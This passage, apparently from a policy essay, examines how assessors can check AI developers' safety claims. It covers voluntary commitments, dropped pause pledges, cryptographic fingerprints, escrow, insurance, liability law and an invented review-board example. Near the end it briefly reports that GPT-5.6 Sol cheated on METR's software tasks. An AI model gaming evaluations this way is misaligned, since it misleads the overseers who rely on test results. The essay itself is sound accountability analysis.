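In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies publicly agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, on subjects such as safety testing and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%.

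A zero on an indicator means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly on what they did. The commitments were also worded vaguely enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any constructive step, even if they also did something that worked against the commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

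All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell those models. Eleven scored zero for disclosure about protecting model weights, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible with 11 zeros if none of the other companies scored above two-thirds.) Security justifies withholding some of this information, but at least one company met each of the three indicators on this subject, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

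These promises had a published text and a list of signatories, and most of the companies had more than 15 months to produce evidence. Outsiders still couldn't confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised. A company could have quietly ignored one of these promises with little risk of exposure, and the risk would be even lower for a promise made in a private meeting.

### Pledges to pause

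Axios reported in July 2026 that reviewers for the AI Safety Index called it "moving the goalposts" when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their public pledges to pause. These companies still took the top four places in the Index, although their grades were poor, with Anthropic's C+ the best, and the Index covers much more than pledges. But if a company can drop a major pledge and still rank above rivals that may never have made one, the pledge did little to bind it.

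Developers have reasons for changing their commitments. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, examined a case involving Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which match stricter safeguards to more dangerous models. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, but its policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests for level 4 it had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. Anthropic said it has a rigorous process for such changes, which the board must approve. It later added that its current policy did define the level 4 thresholds.

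Whether Anthropic broke the promise is debatable, because it had applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without deciding that the model definitely needed them. A company should also be able to correct a safety policy as it learns more, or it will write only policies that can never embarrass it. But the journalist could question the change only because the old wording was still available. The main page listing past versions did not mention that Anthropic had removed the promise, though a marked-up copy linked from that page showed the removal.

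Competition is harder to dismiss as a reason. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told the same journalist in 2024 that voluntary commitments work for a time, until companies get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. That is a serious argument against pledging to pause alone, but companies could have foreseen this problem when they made their pledges.

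In November 2026 Anthropic suffered a public penalty. The Next Web reported on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called it "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement also criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including some who want AI to advance faster. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic has lost customers, investors or staff as a result.

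Critics could cite this pledge because it was in writing, unlike the promise not to advance the frontier that some people remember Anthropic making. However, they were punishing Anthropic for a policy change it had made openly. A company that left its pledge in place but ignored it in private might have escaped criticism, so assessors should be harder on undisclosed breaches than on announced changes.

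### Terms that make a confidential lie riskier

An assessor who has to keep a claim confidential can still try to raise the developer's chance of exposure or its loss if exposed. The easiest way is to ask for a clause in the confidentiality agreement that lets her publish the claim if it proves false. In the invented example, this would move the chance of exposure from 1% back towards 10%, because she could speak whenever someone discovered the truth. She and the developer would need to agree on who decides whether the claim is false, perhaps an arbitrator. The clause doesn't prove the claim or help anyone discover a lie.

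She can also ask for a named person to sign the claim. A large company may recover from a scandal fairly quickly, but a head of safety who signed a false statement might never again get a job that depends on trust. His signature is stronger evidence if he is well known in his field and has no plans to retire. But he may still be mistaken, or have checked as little as Theranos's directors did.

### Fingerprints and sealed documents

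A developer can commit itself to a document without showing it to anyone, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint. A mathematical function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and the function's designers meant it to be practically impossible to construct a second file with the same one. For a safety review, it could work like this:

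1. The developer adds a long random number to the file that contains the review and computes the fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprint with the date and a short description, such as "pre-release review of Model X".
3. On an agreed date, when the contents are less sensitive, it gives the assessor the file.
4. She computes the fingerprint herself and checks that it matches.

A match shows that the developer had exactly this file when it published the fingerprint, so nobody can have written the review later, after a scandal, or removed an awkward paragraph since then. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, if the file contained only the word "passed" or "failed", anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

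A matching fingerprint does not show that the review is accurate, or that anyone ran the tests it describes. A dishonest developer could write two contradictory reviews, publish a fingerprint of each and later produce the more convenient one. To prevent this, developers should publish a numbered list with one fingerprint per claim. If a developer never hands over the file, the assessor can prove that it refused, but not what the file contains.

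Fingerprints also make leaks more credible. If an employee gives a journalist the original file, anyone can check it against the published fingerprint, and the developer can't plausibly call it a forgery. A developer that has published a fingerprint of a damaging document therefore has more reason to fear exposure.

The two sides can place the file with a third party so that the developer can't withhold or delete it. Lawyers call this escrow, and software buyers use it to make sure they get a program's code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A law firm could hold the safety review and give it to the assessor on a fixed date, or earlier if there is a serious incident. If the firm can't open the file, it can confirm only that it received one. It is better if the firm may open it and confirm that it contains, say, a review dated before the release, with the reviewers' comments. Even then, the assessor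 has no evidence that the review is true, and the developer may argue about whether an incident was serious enough for the firm to hand it over early.

### Insurance

Insurers lose money if they believe false claims, so they have a reason to check. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects that some will demand safety audits before they cover AI developers or businesses that rely on AI models (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He has an interest in this, because he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits and has a specialist AI insurer among its donors, but the argument is sound. A developer that gives an insurer a false answer also risks the insurer refusing to pay out, so an assessor checking a safety claim should ask to see what the developer told its insurer about the same subject.

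An insurer checks only what affects its own payments. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to find out which is more likely. Insurance can also weaken the bond, because it covers part of the developer's loss. A policy shows that an insurer accepted the risk at some price, not that any particular safety claim is true, and outsiders rarely learn the price or what the insurer examined.

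### Liability for false statements

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their published safety framework. The ban could apply to a private assurance to an assessor, because it is not limited to published statements. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

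The attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation, so even a developer certain to pay the maximum would keep $49 million of the $50 million gain in the example. The publicity and the state's demands for internal records would probably hurt more than the fine. The attorney general would also have to prove what the developer said, which is difficult if the only evidence is an assessor's memory of a conversation. A false claim about something else, such as how many people work on safety, might not be covered. A statement made under this law could be true, reasonable but mistaken, or a lie the developer expected to get away with.

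A company can lose much more by misleading investors. Theranos's shares never traded on a stock exchange, but a jury still convicted Holmes of defrauding people who had bought them. Some of the false claims were spoken, and the jury heard recordings of her telling investors about the military's supposed use of the device. The jury acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients. The appeals court upheld her convictions in a revised ruling in December 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*).

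American law is stricter when a company offers shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can be personally liable too, unless they show they made a reasonable investigation. This makes some safety claims more like accounting fraud, because a lie that mainly endangers strangers now also harms investors. Brundage told Kahn that listed AI companies could face shareholder lawsuits or SEC action if they had failed to employ safety auditors and something then went wrong that made the share price fall sharply.

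Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 shows how reputational bonding could help an assessor. According to Infobae, the filing stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An engineer who exaggerated this figure over lunch would have risked little, but a false figure in a securities filing could lead to a lawsuit, so the company had good reason to check it. Readers still can't see the data, though, and they can't interpret the figure without knowing what Anthropic counts as a code contribution.

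Liability also depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the statement important. Such an investor would probably care how much code an AI system writes, because that affects what the company might earn, but may not care whether a committee reviewed one internal model before employees used it. Company lawyers can also avoid most of the risk of liability by using vague language.

An assessor who hears a private claim from a company that files such documents should check whether they include it. If they don't, she can ask whether the company would include it next time. A refusal proves little, since filings omit many true facts. But if an employee tells her that safety staff review every model before release, and the filing states only that the company "seeks to maintain appropriate review processes", she should rely on the filing's version until she sees the reviews.

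## Checking one claim by all four methods

Suppose a manager at an AI developer tells an assessor, in confidence, "Every model was reviewed by our safety board before staff used it." This example is invented, but developers give assurances like it.

Taken literally, it is almost certainly false, because the engineers who build a model have to use it before anyone can review it. The survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to companies avoids this problem by separating "development access", for teams that are testing or improving a model, from "broad deployment", when many teams can use it for normal work. The assessor can borrow that distinction. Once she and the manager have also agreed what counts as a separate model, the claim might read:

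> Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, the company gave staff outside the development teams access to 11 models. Before staff got access to each model, the safety board recorded a decision on the version they would receive. This statement is false if staff used a twelfth model, if any decision came after access began, or if the board reviewed a different version.

We can compare the four methods by imagining two versions of the company. In the first, the claim is true. In the second, the board reviewed ten models in time but approved an eleventh, Model K, eight days after staff got it. The board never saw Model L, a research model that staff also used but nobody put on the list.

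### Structured access

The assessor asks to visit the company's offices and read the log of the system that gives staff access to models. For each model, she needs the date when someone outside the development team first used it.

The log shows 11 models if the claim is true and 12 if it is false, in which case she has found Model L. Model K looks normal because the log doesn't record what the board did.

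Reading the log might take her two days, though the company may need longer to arrange the visit. The log would reveal the names of unreleased models and how many people use them, so she could agree to take away only code names and dates.

A determined developer could run Model L on a system she doesn't know about, or label ordinary use as development. To rule this out, she would need a full account of the developer's computing power, which she would get only at the third of the four AI Assurance Levels.

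### Document requests

She asks for the board's decision on each of the 11 models, with the version number, the papers the board read and the file's editing history. With so few models, she can read every decision rather than a sample.

If the claim is true, each decision was made before staff first used the model and refers to the right version. If it is false, the decision on Model K was made eight days after staff first used it. She can see the delay only if she has the date of first use, either from the log or from the message that told staff the model was available. She learns nothing about Model L from the documents, because she can't request the review of a model she has never heard of.

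This takes the company a few hours if it keeps good records. The board's papers may describe dangerous abilities in detail, but the company can redact those parts and leave the dates and decisions.

The developer could forge or backdate a decision, although the editing history and the calendar might reveal this. It could also hold a five-minute meeting about each model and approve them all, which would make the claim true but the reviews worth very little.

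### A whistleblower channel

She sends the written claim to the people who should know whether it is true, with a promise from the company that they may contradict it. But each person may know only part of what is needed to answer. Board members know which models they reviewed, and engineers know which models they used. If nobody who used Model L knows that the board never reviewed it, everyone can honestly answer "don't know".

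She should therefore ask the two groups different questions. She sends the engineers the list of 11 models and asks whether staff used any others. She asks board members whether they decided on each model before staff had it. If the claim is false, an engineer may name Model L, which isn't on the list, and a board member may remember that the board decided on Model K after staff had it. If nobody objects, she learns less, since silence is weak evidence when staff are afraid to speak.

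Collecting the replies could take two or three weeks, mostly because lawyers have to write the promise. The check reveals few secrets to anyone outside the company. The developer could defeat it by leaving the users of Model L off the list of people to ask, or by making all its staff afraid to reply.

### Reputational bonding

Before reading the log, she asks the head of safety to sign the claim, and asks for a clause that lets her publish it if it proves false. She also tells the company that she will read the log. The company gains from a lie only if exposure is unlikely, and her visit makes exposure more likely.

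If the claim is true, the head of safety will probably sign, perhaps after checking the records himself. If it is false and he knows it, he may refuse or change the wording to "every model covered by our release policy". That edit suggests that the policy leaves some models out, and she can ask which. If he has never heard of Model L, he will sign in good faith.

Bonding takes a week or two of legal work and reveals almost no secrets. A developer can defeat it by choosing a signer who knows little. For later models, the board could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each decision before staff get access, but this can't help with decisions it has already made.

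### Which method suits which claim

Structured access revealed Model L, and the documents revealed Model K. The results would be different for other kinds of claim. The ratings below are judgements and assume that the developer cooperates reasonably well.

| Kind of claim | Structured access | Document requests | Whistleblower channel | Reputational bonding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A process exists | Weak: logs seldom show a policy | Strong: the policy itself | Fair: staff know if anyone told them about it | Fair: a lie is easy to expose |
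| The developer followed it | Strong for dates and missing models | Strong if the list is complete | Fair: knowledge is often split | Weak: breaches seldom come out |
| It spent resources | Strong for computing power, weak for staff numbers | Strong: payroll and budgets | Fair: people know their own team | Fair, and better in a securities filing |
| A test gave a result | Strong: she can rerun it | Fair: raw answers and scores | Fair: may reveal unreported tests | Fair if outsiders can rerun it |
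| It will do something | None until the promise falls due | Weak: shows that the company adopted the promise | Weak: shows whether staff are preparing | Fair if the promise is public |

Only bonding gives the developer a reason to keep a promise, while the other three methods can only gather evidence about the promise. If the promise was made in confidence, even bonding does little unless the assessor has the right to publish a breach.

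### When two checks count as one

An assessor who has read the log and the documents may feel that she has checked the claim twice. Whether she has depends on where the material came from. The chance that two checks both miss a false claim is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

Suppose each check would miss a false claim 30% of the time. If two checks are independent, so that a miss by the first doesn't make a miss by the second more likely, both miss it 9% of the time. But say she takes the company's list of 11 models, looks up only those models in the log, and then requests only their reviews. If the first check missed the false claim because Model L wasn't on the list, the second will miss it for the same reason, so the chance that both miss stays close to 30%.

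If she started out 70% confident in the claim, and a true claim always passes, one clean check raises her confidence to 89%. A second independent check raises it to 96%. A second check that relies on the same list as the first leaves it at 89%.

The same applies when a second assessor repeats the work of the first. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI invited outside experts to review its methods and results for one expensive kind of test, rather than run similar tests themselves. They suggested improvements, and OpenAI adopted some. This is a sensible use of experts, but if OpenAI left out a result, having more people review the same material might not reveal it.

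A signed statement and an interview do little to confirm each other if the signer asked the same colleague whom the assessor later interviews. The board's minutes and a log that the assessor searches herself confirm each other much better, because different people or systems created them for different reasons. An answer from a cloud provider or an outside tester is independent of almost anything in the company's files if the company did not draft it. An insider's report is independent of the documents if he saw the events himself and the company did not choose him. At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues ask for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies".

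In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research was a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the survey along with private documents and answers from Anthropic, and concluded that the evidence in the report did not establish the claim. METR still agreed with the claim because of independent evidence that a badly worded staff survey could not have affected. Its own tests pointed the same way, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field.

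Material from the developer can still disprove a claim. Anthropic stated in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the danger threshold. Five had first given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic had then questioned them individually. When METR asked for details, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the report's statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

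### The order of work

An assessor without legal power depends on the developer's patience, so she should start with requests that take little work to answer and might settle the matter early.

1. She agrees the wording with the manager and asks the company to keep its logs and messages.
2. She asks for the signature and a signed list of models, and explains that she will compare the list with other records.
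3. She asks for one decision, on the most recent model. If the company can't produce it within two weeks and has no good reason, she can stop there and record the claim as unsupported.
4. She reads the access log and looks for models missing from the list.
5. She requests every decision, including any for models that she found only in the log.
6. She puts the claim to the staff. This comes late because it needs the most cooperation, and by then she knows what to ask.
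7. She shows the company any discrepancy and gives it time to explain before she publishes.

The whole process could easily take two months. METR needed just over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, to review one section of Anthropic's report. She should stop after the third step if the claim would barely change her verdict.

A regulator should begin by talking to insiders, whom the law may protect for doing so. They can tell it what the board is called and which models to ask about before the company knows that anyone is interested. The regulator should then order the company to preserve its records, and demand the list, the log and the decisions by the same deadline, so that nobody has time to alter one to fit another. After comparing them, it can question the chair of the board and the engineer who gave staff access to Model L, under oath if the law allows. If it can already punish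 a false answer, it needs a separate signed statement less.

### Scoring what remains unchecked

Often the assessor will finish with a claim that she could not check. She might give it no credit, give it partial credit, or publish it with a label that describes the evidence. Suppose a verified safety review is worth 10 points and an unverified assurance is worth 3 under the partial rule:

| What the developer did | No credit | Partial credit | Label |
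|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed every model and shows the records | 10 | 10 | Seen |
| Reviewed every model but only says so | 0 | 3 | Said |
| Skipped some reviews but says it did them all | 0 | 3 | Said |
| Skipped some reviews and admits it | 0 | 0 | Admitted |

Giving no credit rewards developers for showing their records. It is hard on a developer that did the work but can't show it.

Partial credit is kinder to that developer, but it also gives three points to the one that lied and none to the one that told the truth. An off-the-record assurance is weak evidence that the review took place, and only while developers that skipped the review give it less often than those that did it. Once developers that skipped the review learn that the assurance earns points, they will give it more often. If they give it as often as developers that did the review, she will be awarding points for an assurance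 that is no longer evidence of a review.

Labels avoid the problem because nobody has to decide what an assurance is worth in points. Four are enough for most claims:

- **Said:** someone at the company made the statement.
- **Signed:** a named manager signed an exact version of it.
- **Seen:** the assessor read records from the time, and she states who chose them.
- **Tested:** she compared the claim with evidence that the developer did not choose, or reran the test.

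A label describes the work the assessor did, not how certain the answer is. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. "Tested" would be the right label for either, so the assessor also has to explain the result.

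Labels also need dates. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. The label on the invented claim would apply only to the models that staff received between January and June.

The main weakness of labels is that many readers look only at the grade. The best rule is therefore to publish the label but calculate the grade only from claims that the assessor has seen or tested. A signed claim gets a better label than a spoken one, but no points until records support it. An admission should score no worse than a refusal to answer, or developers will learn to refuse. For a small developer, the assessor can make the "seen" label easy to earn, for example by reading three decisions over a video call.

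She can't even label a confidential claim "said" unless the company agrees. If it refuses, she should print "no publishable evidence", as she would if it had told her nothing. She can also ask for permission to announce that she is checking something. Anthropic could veto METR's review entirely, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if a veto had stopped it from appearing. When METR (2026) published in May, it released one version about the original report and another that allowed for expected corrections, so readers could see which criticisms had led to changes.

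The AI Safety Index combines labels with partial credit. The Future of Life Institute published the companies' survey answers and highlighted them in its reviewers' grading sheets, so readers can identify the evidence that rests on a company's own word. But the reviewers could weigh the evidence as they liked, so readers can't tell how much an answer affected a grade. One of the index's 37 indicators also records whether a company returned the survey.

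The five companies that answered took the top five places. This may be because companies that do more safety work are also more willing to describe it. But Z.ai, which answered, finished fifth with a score of 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, finished sixth with 0.87. Even a little credit for answering could have decided their order.

### A score for a text

Some ratings assess only what companies have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best score any company got on each criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

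These scores measure what companies promise in their documents. If a company promised in its framework that a safety board would review every model before staff used it, the framework would earn the same marks whether or not the board ever met. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, although its framework also lets the company's leaders make decisions without the group. An assessor can't tell from the score whether the group reviewed any particular model.

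xAI scored 75% for its commitments to disclose risks to the public. Yet Stelling and colleagues point out that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised in its framework to share test results. The opposite error is also possible, since a careful company may write little down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

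A company can also raise such a score by rewriting the document, without changing what its staff do. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can look for bias, but good drafting advice can raise a score even when the scoring is unbiased.

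The scores still help someone checking a private claim, because they show whether a company has published anything specific enough to compare the claim with. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could be involved in safety decisions. The third version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which lowered the company's score. An assessor who heard that "our safety board" had reviewed a model would now have to ask which board the speaker meant, whereas before she could have asked each named council for its minutes.
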